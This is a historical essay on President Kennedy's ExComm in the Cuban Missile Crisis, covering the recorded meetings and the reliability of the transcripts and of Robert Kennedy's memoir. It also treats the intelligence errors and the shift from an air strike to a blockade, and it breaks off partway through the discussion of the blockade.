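# Kennedy's ExComm in the Cuban Missile Crisis as a Model for Committee Decisions in a Crisis

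## What was the ExComm, and how do we know what it said?

The Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, was the group of senior officials who advised President John F. Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The Soviet Union had begun to install nuclear missiles in Cuba while denying it, and for the first week Kennedy's advisers met in secret to plan a response. Kennedy taped many of the meetings and told almost nobody. Historians can therefore listen to much of the debate, which is rare for any government decision, especially one that could have led to nuclear war.

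Cuba lies 90 miles off Florida, and missiles there could reach most of the continental United States, as the historian David Coleman explains in his *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*. The White House had also publicly warned on 4 September that "the gravest issues would arise" if offensive weapons were found on the island, and nine days later Kennedy promised to do whatever American security required if the Soviet build-up became offensive. Kennedy also feared that if he let the missiles stay, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, would next try to take West Berlin, according to Philip Zelikow and Ernest May (2001), who draw on the tapes in their *Preface* to *The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy*. No conventional force could hold the city, so Kennedy would then have had to abandon some two and a half million people or use nuclear weapons.

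The Soviet plan involved two kinds of missile. The SS-4, a medium-range ballistic missile, had a range of 1,020 nautical miles (about 1,900 kilometres), enough to hit Savannah, New Orleans or the Panama Canal. The SS-5, an intermediate-range missile, could fly 2,200 nautical miles (about 4,100 kilometres) and carry a warhead of three to five megatons. *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Welch and Blight 1987) cites a CIA memorandum of 19 October for these figures. The United States had comparable Jupiter missiles close to the Soviet Union, with fifteen in Turkey and more in Italy. Turkey owned its Jupiters, but the Americans kept custody of the warheads.

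### The thirteen days in outline

Coleman's account, filled out from Welch and Blight and from the State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, gives this order of events:

- 14 October: an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographs missile sites in Cuba.
- 15 October: CIA photo analysts recognise what the pictures show and report it late in the day.
- 16 October: McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, tells Kennedy at 8:45 in the morning. The advisers meet shortly before noon and again that evening.
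- 18 October: Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, tells Kennedy in the Oval Office that his government has no intention of putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy does not reveal what he knows.
- 21 October: by this date Kennedy has turned away from a surprise air strike and settled on a naval blockade.
- 22 October: Kennedy announces the discovery and the blockade on television at 7 p.m. American forces go to DEFCON 3.
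- 23 October: the White House publishes the list of weapons that ships may not bring to Cuba.
- 24 and 25 October: some Soviet ships turn back. The Navy stops others, finds no offensive weapons and lets them pass. With no end in sight, the Strategic Air Command, which controlled most American nuclear weapons, moves to DEFCON 2.
- 26 October: a long private letter from Khrushchev hints that he will withdraw if the United States promises not to invade Cuba.
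- 27 October: a second letter, this one public, demands the removal of the Jupiters from Turkey as well. A surface-to-air missile brings down a U-2 over Cuba and kills the pilot. In the evening Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, meets the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.
- 28 October: Khrushchev announces over Moscow radio that he will dismantle the missiles and ship them home.

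The blockade stayed in force until 20 November, when the Soviets agreed to remove their IL-28 bombers too. The United States withdrew its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in April 1963, keeping a private assurance (the missile trade) that the administration concealed.

"Quarantine" was the administration's name for the blockade. Legally, a blockade presupposes a state of war, and the milder word helped win the support of the Organization of American States. The quarantine was also narrower than a full blockade. The published list of prohibited cargo covered surface-to-surface missiles, bomber aircraft, bombs, air-to-surface rockets, warheads and the equipment to operate them, so ships carrying other cargo could pass.

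DEFCON, short for "defense condition", is the American scale of military readiness. It runs from 5, the normal peacetime state, to 1, a full war footing. At DEFCON 2, forces are fully ready for hostilities. Welch and Blight wrote in 1987 that American nuclear forces had gone to that level only once, in the missile crisis. During the crisis, an eighth of the B-52 bomber fleet was in the air at any hour.

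### Who sat in the group, and who decided

Fifteen men met in the Cabinet Room on the morning of 16 October, without a charter or a formal name. Kennedy formally established the committee six days later, on 22 October, the day of his television address, with *National Security Action Memorandum 196* (1962). The brief memorandum gives the committee's purpose as the "effective conduct of the operations of the Executive Branch in the current crisis", sets a daily meeting at ten in the morning, makes the president chairman and lists twelve other regular members by office.

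In October 1962 the holders of those offices were Lyndon Johnson (vice president), Dean Rusk (secretary of state), Robert McNamara (secretary of defense), Douglas Dillon (secretary of the treasury), Robert Kennedy (attorney general), John McCone (director of central intelligence), George Ball (under secretary of state), Roswell Gilpatric (deputy secretary of defense), General Maxwell Taylor (chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff), Llewellyn Thompson (ambassador-at-large and former ambassador in Moscow), Theodore Sorensen (special counsel and speechwriter) and Bundy. Others attended when Kennedy wanted them, including Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations.

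The ExComm held its first formal meeting on 23 October. The decision for which it is best known, the choice of a quarantine over an air strike, came before it legally existed. Historians use the name for the whole thirteen days, which is convenient but makes the first week sound more orderly than it was.

The memorandum gave the members no vote. They advised Kennedy, who made the decisions, sometimes against nearly all of them, as he did over the Jupiters on 27 October. In the words of the historian Barton Bernstein, "they were the president's men and he was the president." Sheldon Stern quotes that line in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Trollope Ploy Myth*, for History News Network. Stern was historian at the Kennedy Library and, by his own account, in that job became the first person outside the ExComm to hear the tapes. He notes that Kennedy attended every meeting except during two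 short campaign trips, on 17 and 20 October. Members still seem to have spoken freely in front of him. In History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)*, Stern writes that they talked with little regard for rank and disagreed with the president, now and then almost rudely.

### The tapes and the transcripts

In the summer of 1962 Kennedy asked a Secret Service agent, Robert Bouck, to hide recording equipment in the White House. Bouck put two microphones behind drapes on the outside wall of the Cabinet Room and two more in the Oval Office, and ran the wires to tape recorders in the basement. Kennedy controlled the Cabinet Room machine with a buzzer-like switch at his place at the table. His secretary, Evelyn Lincoln, knew about the system. Robert Kennedy knew by some point in 1963, but Zelikow and May could not establish whether he knew during the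 crisis. Sorensen, one of the president's closest aides, was astonished to learn of it later.

Kennedy controlled the recorder and could have used it to shape the record. Zelikow and May take this concern seriously but mostly reject it. Kennedy surely left the machine off when he wanted no record. But he had no reason to think anyone would hear the tapes without his permission, he could not know which positions would later look wise, and he said things that would have hurt him badly in public. Early in the crisis, for example, he said of his September warning about missiles in Cuba, "Last month I should have said that we don't care," which he probably would have kept to himself if he had been speaking for posterity.

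A second worry is that someone tampered with the tapes after Kennedy's death, while his family held them. At least one archivist suspected that people working for the family had removed awkward material between 1973 and 1975. Zelikow and May conclude that any tampering was limited to removals. The Secret Service had numbered the reels, so gaps are visible, and the gaps and blanks that Zelikow and May can date fall in August 1962 and June 1963, outside the missile crisis.

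The transcripts are less reliable than the tapes. The library made some of its own but stopped in 1983, partly because several archivists did not want to give official standing to transcribers' mistakes. The journal *International Security* printed excerpts from the meetings of 16 October in 1985, and two years later Bundy transcribed the meetings of 27 October. Zelikow and May published a much fuller set with Harvard University Press in 1997. Stern attacked that edition as seriously flawed, and the two editors themselves describe their 2001 version, produced with a larger team, as more complete and accurate. The 2001 version is therefore the better source for quotations, and the recordings are better still. The cover sheet of the library's typescript of the first meeting, which survives in the CIA's *Off-the-Record Meeting on Cuba* (1962), carries a warning to check every quotation against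 the recording.

Transcripts of the ExComm recordings differ on a word General Taylor used on 16 October. Kennedy had wondered aloud what the Soviets wanted with missiles in Cuba, and Taylor answered that they would supplement the Soviet force of intercontinental missiles. In the transcript on the JFK Library's site, Taylor calls that force "deceptive", with a question mark to show that the transcriber was guessing. Stern prints "defective", which makes far better sense, since a country with poor long-range missiles has a reason to move short-range ones closer.

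Other gaps in the record cannot be filled. The same transcript is full of unintelligible words and unidentified speakers, and censors have cut lines that remain classified. The microphones covered only two rooms in the West Wing. Another machine in the president's living quarters recorded almost nothing, and the system did not capture conversations in corridors or at the State Department.

The most serious gap in the recordings is on the evening of 27 October, when Kennedy took a few advisers aside for about twenty minutes and settled what his brother should tell Dobrynin. He did not switch on the recorder, and Stern doubts that anyone will ever know whether he forgot. The participants' recollections, which the National Security Archive has collected, disagree about who was there. Bundy lists nine people, Sorensen spoke of six, and Rusk names five.

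Written records, including minutes of meetings that nobody taped, fill some of the gaps. Taylor and General Marshall Carter, the deputy director of the CIA, each wrote an account of the first meeting, and the State Department's *October 1962*, a catalogue of documents, includes notes from the Joint Chiefs' own discussions. After a meeting with nine advisers on 18 October, Kennedy went to the Oval Office and dictated his recollection of what they had said. These records are valuable, but their writers chose what to include and rarely captured hesitation or tone.

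### How far to trust *Thirteen Days*

For almost thirty years, most readers knew the ExComm through Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969), which appeared the year after his assassination and presents him as a steady voice against a surprise attack. American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces the heroic view of his role to this book and finds that view still widespread nearly four decades later.

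Stern's case against it, which he sets out point by point in *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, also for History News Network, is that the account of the meetings is largely fiction. Some of his points are simple to check. The memoir has Rusk frequently absent because of other duties; the tapes have him at all but one of the recorded meetings, where he talked a great deal. (This can't exclude absences from the untaped sessions of the first week.)

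The more important charge concerns Robert Kennedy himself. Arthur Schlesinger's 1978 biography called him "a dove from the start" and quoted his remark on 16 October that bombing the missile sites and airfields would "kill an awful lot of people". On the tape, he leads into that remark by saying, "We have the fifth one, really, which is the invasion." Stern concludes that Kennedy thought bombing too weak and wanted to invade. The morning passage alone doesn't quite establish this, since it could be read as a list of options with their drawbacks. But that evening Robert Kennedy suggested that they might "get it over with and take our losses", and wondered about staging an incident as a pretext for war. Matthew Hayes, a historian who defended him in 2019, answers that Kennedy was pressing the group to look at every alternative and hedged what he said. Stern listened to the tape again and heard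 no hedging. Even on Hayes's reading, "a dove from the start" is wrong, and Robert Kennedy's memoir leaves out most of what he said when it states simply that he supported McNamara in favour of a blockade. Stern had worked on Robert Kennedy's 1968 presidential campaign and did not expect these findings.

Robert Kennedy had charge of the tapes while he was writing his memoir, and Zelikow and May think he almost certainly listened to some of them. Nearly all the passages he attributes to "diaries" seem to come from the recordings. Agreement between the memoir and a tape is therefore not independent confirmation. Bad memory is also a less likely explanation for the places where they differ.

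Robert Kennedy's memoir is still useful mainly for its account of his meeting with Dobrynin on 27 October, which no American microphone recorded. The only other account by a participant is the cable Dobrynin sent to Moscow that night. It supports much of the memoir's version, including that Kennedy raised the lost plane, asked for an answer the next day and insisted that this was not an ultimatum. The two accounts differ on the Jupiter missiles, and in 1989 Sorensen, who had edited the book, admitted that he had cut an explicit reference to the missiles being part of the deal. The memoir can therefore be used as evidence of that conversation if it is read alongside the cable. For who argued what in the Cabinet Room, the tapes should take precedence wherever they exist.

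The case is also used to think about decisions on advanced AI.

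## What did the committee know, and what did it get wrong?

On 19 September 1962, less than four weeks before a U-2 photographed the missile sites, the heads of the American intelligence agencies approved Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, which predicted that the Soviet Union would probably not put such missiles in Cuba. The estimate explained the arms pouring into the island as an effort to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. A cable in McCone's files, *Telegram 78480 from McCone, September 19*, contains its conclusions. The estimate acknowledged that medium- and intermediate-range missiles would bring Moscow "considerable military advantage", but it considered a submarine base more likely and called either one "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, explains that missiles would risk American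 intervention, and that the analysts saw no sign of a change in Soviet policy large enough to make Moscow accept that risk.

According to Coleman (2007), in *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*, Khrushchev authorised Operation Anadyr, the Soviet build-up in Cuba, on 24 May. Kennedy's public warnings in September came almost four months later, too late to influence the decision.

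### The September estimate

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Board of National Estimates, defended the forecast in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), an article for the agency's classified journal. His best argument is that the most important reports came too late. The CIA's inspector general went through the reports from observers in Cuba and found eight that could be connected with offensive weapons. Kent thought that two or three of the eight should have made anyone stop and think, but none of those had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly shown observers on the ground to be wrong. An official review held by the National Security Archive supports him on the physical facts, concluding that there was probably no ballistic missile equipment in Cuba when a U-2 flew over on 29 August.

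The analysts' reasoning is harder to defend. Without direct evidence, Kent's analysts asked what a Soviet leader would do, given Moscow's caution in earlier crises and American fury over Castro, and concluded that he would not run the risk. They missed the decision, Kent wrote, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, objects that they assumed Khrushchev knew how angry Americans were about Cuba, and that nobody seems to have tested this assumption. The analysts also overlooked a way around the risk. Khrushchev calculated that Washington would not dare to attack if it learned of the missiles after they were operational, so he planned to keep them secret during construction, when the danger was greatest.

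Kent found some vindication in the outcome, because the Americans reacted as strongly as his analysts had expected and Khrushchev had to retreat. But a forecast of the American reaction was of little use to Kennedy, since he would decide that reaction himself.

McCone had guessed right. In *Soviet MRBMs in Cuba*, a memorandum of 31 October, he records telling a meeting on 10 August that the unidentified Soviet cargoes might include medium-range ballistic missiles. He wrote this after the missiles had been found, but Smith treats his dissent as well documented. He suspected, without any secret source, that the Soviets were installing advanced anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba to hide something more valuable. He was on his honeymoon in France from 23 August to 23 September, according to the CIA's *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962*, while his colleagues finished the estimate.

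The intelligence agencies probably could not have found the missiles in August, but they could have recognized that missiles were possible. They could have done more between 19 September and 14 October, when the first useful observer reports came in. Kent doubted that these reports justified more than softer wording and a note of new uncertainty. Restrictions on information may have made matters worse. Coleman reports that when a U-2 found anti-aircraft missiles at the end of August, Kennedy told Carter to put the news "in the box and nail it shut". *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman 1962), an internal review, discusses a requirement for corroboration from the photographic interpreters and a later ban on publication. If a report could not circulate without a photograph, it could do little to help decide where to take photographs. The president's intelligence advisory board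 rated the agencies poorly for the period before 14 October and highly for the period after it.

### What the photographs showed

Kennedy's first briefing, on 16 October, gave him limited information. In the transcript in the JFK Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings, October 16, 1962*, the CIA's chief photo interpreter, Arthur Lundahl, describes two encampments with at least fourteen missile trailers between them. Sidney Graybeal, a missile specialist, could not yet tell which missile they carried. The objects measured about 67 feet, which fitted either a missile with a range of up to 700 miles or an 1,100-mile missile without its nose cone.

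Kennedy asked, "Is this ready to be fired?" Graybeal said no. When Taylor pressed him, Graybeal conceded that the Soviets could raise and prepare the one missile near a launcher in two or three hours if they had already checked out their equipment.

Two days later the threat looked much greater. The CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962) records the findings of three interagency groups that had examined more film by nine in the evening on 18 October. They identified sixteen SS-4 missiles that the Soviets could fire within 18 hours of a decision to launch, and expected the number to reach 32 within a week. The Soviets were also building eight launch pads near Havana, probably for the longer-range SS-5. In an addendum, the analysts reported two more sites that they had just found and had not included in these totals.

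The figures for missile sites in Cuba on 19 October differ. The CIA memorandum that Welch and Blight use lists three SS-4 sites with four launchers each, two of them operational, and twelve SS-5 pads likely to be ready in December. The interagency groups' revised evaluation of the same day, the State Department's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, lists four SS-4 sites, two operational and two within a week of being operational, and only eight SS-5 pads. The four extra pads in the CIA memorandum are probably those at Remedios, in central Cuba, which the interagency groups had not yet added. Welch and Blight also list 42 Il-28 light bombers, which could carry nuclear weapons about 600 miles.

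These disagreements mattered less than the fact that the estimates were rising. Between the evenings of 18 and 19 October, the number of anti-aircraft missile sites that analysts believed to be operational rose from nine to sixteen. Part of the increase must have come from Soviet progress and part from the analysts catching up with their film, but nobody on the committee could tell how much came from each. The analysts had warned on 18 October that they were describing only "the visible threat".

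The committee was right to doubt that an air strike would destroy every missile in Cuba. The Soviets later said they had brought 42 SS-4 missiles to the island, a figure Washington accepted, but American analysts had confirmed only 33 from photographs. A strike that destroyed all 33 would have left nine, and General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded it, expected to miss some of the known missiles too.

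### "Operational" missiles and missing warheads

At the first meeting, McNamara insisted that any air strike come before the missiles became operational, because afterwards he could not promise to destroy them before the Soviets launched them. Three days later, analysts described two sites as operational. By the time Kennedy chose between an air strike and a blockade, McNamara's condition, taken literally, had already ruled out the strike.

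But people used the word "operational" in different ways. The analysts of 18 October meant that the crews and equipment in place could launch a missile within 18 hours, whether or not a nuclear warhead was available for it. McNamara had treated the warhead as part of readiness. On 16 October he argued that the missiles were probably not ready, since he found it "inconceivable" that the Soviets would leave warheads on an unfenced piece of ground. Ray Cline, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told Welch in 1987 that the term angered Kennedy throughout the crisis, and that the president began each daily briefing by asking whether the warheads were there.

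Nobody could tell him, because a warhead is small and the Soviets could keep it in a bunker, a cave or an ordinary building under guard. Photo interpreters had to look for indirect signs such as domed bunkers and unusual security. On 18 October they had found no storage site of the standard Soviet type, but they listed seven large Cuban munitions depots that the Soviets could convert, and noted that warheads could also be stored on ships or at field sites. A day later they identified what they believed was a warhead bunker under construction near Havana. They advised the government to assume that warheads were present. That was sound advice. The missing fence was a weaker guide, because it supported McNamara's conclusion only if the Soviets kept to their usual practice. Kent's analysts had also assumed in September that the Soviets would do so.

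McNamara and Rusk disagreed about how much this mattered. Rusk thought that if the Soviets fired any missile, the two countries would be in a general nuclear war, so Moscow faced the same enormous decision whether or not a particular missile was ready. McNamara replied that the committee did not know how Moscow communicated with the sites or who controlled the warheads. He worried that an officer in Cuba might fire under attack. He said he would strongly advise against an air attack if he saw a warhead at a site with a working launcher. His willingness to consider an attack therefore depended on not having seen such a warhead, even though American cameras were very unlikely to detect one.

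The quarantine was less sensitive to this ignorance. It could not remove a warhead that had already landed, but it required nobody to know where the warheads were. It could also keep out the SS-5 missiles, none of which ever reached Cuba. (It carried a hidden nuclear risk of its own, in the torpedo aboard the Soviet submarine B-59.)

The table compares American beliefs with later evidence, mostly from Coleman, who draws on Russian sources.

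| Subject | American belief during the crisis | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SS-4 missiles | 33 confirmed in photographs | 42, by the Soviet count |
| SS-5 missiles | Pads under construction, no missiles in sight | None arrived |
| Warheads for the SS-4s | No sighting; analysts advised assuming their presence | Khrushchev claimed on 24 October that they were in Cuba |
| Luna battlefield rockets | Refugee reports, then one launcher in a photograph of 25 October | 36 rockets, 12 of them meant for nuclear warheads |
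| Cruise missiles | All conventional coastal-defence weapons | Two types, one of which had 80 nuclear warheads |
| Soviet troops | Soviet crews at the missile sites; no total in the evaluation of 19 October | Combat regiments as well, with several thousand troops still there months later |
| Authority to fire | Moscow, though analysts had found no communication link | Moscow alone, but the commander in Cuba had the physical means to fire tactical weapons |

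Rusk and McNamara were each partly right on the point in the last row. Soviet orders reserved the decision for Moscow, as Rusk assumed, but the orders could not physically prevent anyone from acting without Moscow's approval.

### The weapons waiting for an invasion

The most dangerous gap in American knowledge concerned tactical nuclear weapons. The Luna, which the Americans called the Frog, was an unguided rocket on a tracked vehicle, with a range of up to 40 kilometres. In Cuba it had a nuclear warhead of about two kilotons. The FKR was a cruise missile with a range of 145 to 175 kilometres and a warhead of 5 to 12 kilotons. It was meant to defend the beaches and to hit the American naval base at Guantánamo, on Cuba's south-eastern coast.

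These weapons became famous in January 1992, when General Anatoli Gribkov, who had helped to organise the Soviet deployment, spoke at a conference in Havana. He seemed to say that Khrushchev had authorised General Issa Pliev, the commander in Cuba, to use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion without asking Moscow. Historians challenged this, and Mark Kramer showed that Soviet commanders were categorically forbidden to use the weapons without explicit orders from Moscow. A document authorising Pliev to use them was drafted, but it was never signed or sent and stayed in a Moscow vault. Pliev could still have fired the weapons, and Coleman thinks he might well have been tempted to if an invasion was about to overrun them.

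In reply to Gribkov, McNamara said that the administration had not known about tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba and might have decided differently if it had. George Ball wrote that nobody on the ExComm knew the Soviets had sent short-range missiles to support their troops. Coleman shows that the committee did know about one type, the Luna. A low-level flight on 25 October photographed a Luna launcher at Remedios, and Kennedy and his advisers heard about it the next day. Yet the tapes and minutes from before Khrushchev gave way on 28 October contain no discussion of what the launcher meant.

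The military planners did react. On the morning of 28 October, the Joint Chiefs told Admiral Robert Dennison, who would have commanded the invasion, to revise his plan and advise whether his forces should carry tactical nuclear weapons too. He asked for them, but the Chiefs and McNamara let him take only nuclear-capable launchers, without nuclear warheads. General William Smith, then Taylor's assistant, recalled in 1992 that they withheld the warheads because they lacked evidence that the Soviets had nuclear weapons in Cuba. If he remembered correctly, then on the question that mattered most to the soldiers who would land, the planners had dropped the analysts' advice to assume that warheads were present.

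Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official at the time, defended his colleagues by saying that they knew of some nuclear-capable rockets but did not seriously believe the rockets had nuclear warheads. This defense has some merit, since a photograph of a launcher doesn't show what kind of warhead its rockets will carry. It is less persuasive as an excuse for their silence, because American officials nearly always compared the Luna with their own Honest John, a rocket known for its nuclear role, and an invasion was still under consideration.

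American analysts did not identify the FKR nuclear cruise missiles during the crisis. They eventually counted about 150 cruise missiles in Cuba, which was roughly right, but took them all for a conventional anti-ship type. The FKRs seem to have been among those still in crates. The analysts recognised that Cuba had cruise missiles for use against land targets only in January 1965, when Castro's army drove some unfamiliar missiles through Havana. On Coleman's figures, 80 of the 92 tactical warheads were for FKRs. The ExComm could hardly have discovered that in thirteen days, and it had no way to learn about the unsigned paper in Moscow.

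These mistakes would have done the most harm if the United States had invaded. American troops, with no nuclear weapons of their own, would have landed within range of Soviet ones. McNamara later said that nobody should believe the United States would have held back a nuclear response if the Soviets had used them. Even reinforcing Guantánamo, a precaution that Taylor and Rusk both proposed on 16 October, could have backfired, because it would have put more Americans at one of the FKRs' main targets.

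### Why had Khrushchev done it?

Taylor told Kennedy on the first morning that the Soviets had put missiles in Cuba because their long-range force was too weak, but this was only one of several explanations. Rusk passed on McCone's theory that Khrushchev lived in fear of American nuclear weapons, including those in Turkey, and wanted Americans to learn how it felt. According to the JFK Library transcript, Rusk then suggested that Khrushchev might mean to trade Cuba for Berlin, or to provoke an American attack on Cuba that would excuse a Soviet move on Berlin. He compared this to 1956, when the Anglo-French attack at Suez coincided with the Soviet suppression of Hungary. He said he was beginning to wonder whether Khrushchev was rational about Berlin at all.

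The committee's theory of Khrushchev's motives affected its choice of policy. If he wanted to improve the nuclear balance, he might settle for something of military value elsewhere. If he wanted a pretext to move against Berlin, bombing Cuba would give him one.

None of these theories was about protecting Cuba, which the September estimate had treated as the main purpose of the build-up. The estimate was wrong about the weapons but at least partly right about the motive, and the discovery of the missiles seems to have discredited both judgements. Missiles that could hit American cities look excessive for defending an island, and the interagency analysts wrote on 19 October that the size of the force pointed to a "prime strategic base".

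Later evidence suggests that defending Cuba was one of Khrushchev's motives after all. Smith, relying on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, writes that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive, feared losing Cuba to an invasion, and probably considered the missiles' strategic value secondary. The timing of the tactical weapons fits this account. Khrushchev added the Luna and FKR warheads to the plan on 7 September, three days after the White House warning and on the same day that Kennedy asked Congress for authority to call up 150,000 reservists. His private letter of 26 October also asked for a promise not to invade. But short-range weapons alone could have threatened an invasion force, so the strategic motive can't be dismissed. The SS-5s in particular need some further explanation, and Taylor gives a good one.

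Khrushchev's fear had a basis that the ExComm knew about. The United States had backed the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961 and had then begun Operation Mongoose, a covert programme of sabotage and subversion against Castro's government under General Edward Lansdale. Rusk, McNamara, Gilpatric, Bundy and Taylor all attended the 10 August meeting on the second phase of Lansdale's work, where McCone gave his early warning about missiles. Washington had suspended Mongoose, but a sabotage team already in Cuba blew up a factory on 8 November, after the crisis had peaked and during the negotiations over the Il-28 bombers.

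This failure differed from missing the FKRs because the members already knew the relevant facts. When covert action came up on the first morning, the suggestion was to expand it. Rusk's long list of possible measures included a move "openly and vigorously" into guerrilla warfare on the island, an appeal to the Organization of American States, and a private message urging Castro to break with Moscow, but not a promise to leave Cuba alone. Kennedy was still reluctant to make such a promise at the end of November, when he told his advisers that he would rather let the Soviet units and their Lunas stay than give Castro a formal guarantee.

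## How did the group move from an air strike to a blockade?

On the first day of the crisis, Kennedy's advisers talked mainly about how much of Cuba to bomb. Four days later he chose a blockade. Some of the men who supported it had wanted an air strike the day before. Tapes cover the main meetings of 16 and 18 October, and Kennedy's meeting on the 19th with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The sessions at the State Department and the formal meeting of 20 October are known only from minutes, notes and recollections.

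The advisers discussed six options, often in combination:

- Acceptance: leave the missiles in place and wait.
- Diplomacy: approach Khrushchev or Castro privately, perhaps with an offer to give up American bases.
- Blockade: stop ships from bringing more weapons to Cuba.
- Limited strike: bomb only the known missile sites. On 18 October the planners thought this would take about 50 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft).
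- Wider air attack: also bomb Soviet bombers, fighters, airfields and anti-aircraft sites. The estimate was 200 sorties on 18 October and 800 two days later.
- Invasion: land troops about a week after the bombing began and occupy the island.

### 16 October: how much to bomb

After the first meeting, the Pentagon worked on plans for a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion, while the State Department looked for ways to act without surprising the allies. After a formal lunch, Kennedy took Adlai Stevenson to the family quarters and showed him the U-2 photographs. He said he supposed the alternatives were to "go in by air and wipe them out" or to find some other way to disable the missiles. Naftali and Zelikow write in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* that Stevenson asked him to explore a peaceful solution before any air strike.

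The Joint Chiefs agreed that afternoon that they would rather do nothing than carry out the smallest attack, which would bomb only the medium-range missiles. Taylor gave Kennedy their reasons that evening. Such a strike would invite reprisals from the aircraft it left untouched, and the United States would never again have the advantage of surprise. He wanted a few days of photography and then "one hard crack" at everything that posed a threat. He also admitted that bombing would never destroy every target and that the full attack might take five days.

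The diplomats proposed a secret message to Castro. Edwin Martin, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, wanted to tell him that Moscow had put his government in danger and might trade him for concessions over Berlin. Castro would have 24 hours to respond. Rusk thought there was perhaps a one in a hundred chance that this would make Castro break with Moscow. The message would also reveal that an attack might be coming.

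McNamara then set out three courses. He expected a purely political approach to fail, and thought it would also rule out force later, because the missiles would become ready while the diplomats talked. The military course was some version of the attack the group had been discussing. The third course, which he said the group had not yet discussed, fell between these two. The United States would watch Cuba openly from the air, use a blockade to keep out further offensive weapons, and threaten to attack the Soviet Union itself if Cuba made any offensive move. He conceded that this plan had major defects.

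### 18 October: the blockade gains ground

Kennedy spent most of 17 October campaigning in Connecticut while his advisers kept meeting. By the time he rejoined them on the 18th, analysts had found what looked like sites for the longer-range SS-5 missile. The transcript in *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) shows that the discovery at first pushed the group towards a larger attack. McNamara said the two smallest strike plans would be inconclusive and risky, and would almost certainly lead to more fighting. He and the Chiefs would now consider nothing short of a full invasion, and only if the Soviets in Cuba had no usable nuclear weapons. Taylor agreed that air power could not stop work on the new sites, since "you can't destroy a hole in the ground."

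McCone reported that former president Eisenhower also leaned towards all-out action, with a concentrated attack on Havana to remove the government quickly and with little loss of life. The best argument for invasion was that only occupation could guarantee that no missiles remained. Kennedy objected that invasions are hazardous and that thousands of Americans might die. He also thought Khrushchev would find a week or more of fighting harder to tolerate than a strike that was over in a day.

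Rusk had asked how the missiles changed the military position of the two superpowers. McNamara answered that in his personal opinion they didn't change it at all, though he knew the Chiefs and many others in his department disagreed. He called the missiles a political problem, which required action to hold the alliance together and to deal with Khrushchev and the American public. General Earle Wheeler, the Army chief of staff, reasonably argued for the Chiefs' side the next day that the Soviets had few long-range missiles, so the shorter-range ones in Cuba greatly increased the damage the Soviets could do. Kennedy sided mostly with McNamara. He told the Chiefs that if the Soviets didn't have enough intercontinental missiles now, they would have them in a year.

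McNamara's claim that the missiles made no military difference weakened the case for risking nuclear war to destroy them quickly, because it implied that they added little to the danger Americans already lived with. Kennedy pointed out that the allies already thought Americans "slightly demented" about Cuba. Europeans would be even less likely to support an attack if the secretary of defense himself thought the missiles militarily unimportant. But the claim did not by itself favour a blockade, since McNamara had said only minutes earlier that invasion was the only military action worth considering.

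Berlin made the problem worse, because Kennedy expected Khrushchev to answer an attack on Cuba by seizing West Berlin. The advisers agreed that the American garrison there would fight and that the Soviets would overrun it. Taylor said that the next step was general war. "You mean nuclear exchange?" Kennedy asked, and Taylor replied, "Guess you have to." Soon afterwards Kennedy said that the real question was which action would lessen the chances of a nuclear exchange, "which obviously is the final failure", while keeping some unity with the allies.

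But Berlin could also be an argument for force. Taylor thought action in Cuba would make the American promise to defend Berlin more believable, and Bundy thought he might be right. Even Llewellyn Thompson, the former ambassador in Moscow, who opposed an immediate strike, said the best argument for one was its effect on Khrushchev's thinking about Berlin.

### The Pearl Harbor objection

George Ball said on 18 October that a strike without warning would be "like Pearl Harbor". He expected that of the Soviet Union but not of his own country, and he wanted Khrushchev to have 24 hours' notice. Robert Kennedy, who had talked of invasion and a staged pretext two days earlier, now said that Ball had "a hell of a good point". He said that Americans had feared a Soviet first strike for fifteen years and insisted that they would never launch one, and now they proposed to do it to a small country.

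The president tried to keep the air strike while removing the surprise. He suggested revealing the missiles on Friday afternoon and bombing them on Saturday, so that everyone would know about them first. Taylor said that the forces could be ready on the 21st, and Kennedy replied that Sunday had "historic disadvantages". (The Japanese had attacked Pearl Harbor on a Sunday.)

Warning Khrushchev before a strike also had problems. Dillon doubted that Khrushchev could promise anything Washington would believe. McCone feared that Khrushchev would draw the United States into negotiations it couldn't escape while the Soviets finished the missiles. Charles Bohlen, a Soviet specialist who had just left Washington, had written the best reply in a note that Rusk read aloud. He wanted to send Khrushchev a private letter before any military action. He thought that if Khrushchev meant to answer with general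 war, he would do so whether or not the letter came first. Bohlen also called the belief in a limited, quick strike "an illusion" and said such a strike would lead step by step to total war with Cuba.

A blockade gave Khrushchev time to retreat before any bombing. He also could not delay the first American move by offering talks, because the United States would already have acted by the time he replied.

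### Thompson's plan and McNamara's comparison

Thompson proposed the fullest version of the blockade on 18 October. The United States would stop weapons at sea, demand that the Soviets dismantle the missiles already in Cuba, watch the sites, and bomb them if the Soviets made them ready. He doubted that Soviet ships would resist, particularly if the blockade had a legal basis, because Moscow attached surprising importance to legal forms. He said the blockade would probably lead to fighting in the end, but from a better position and with much less danger of a big war.

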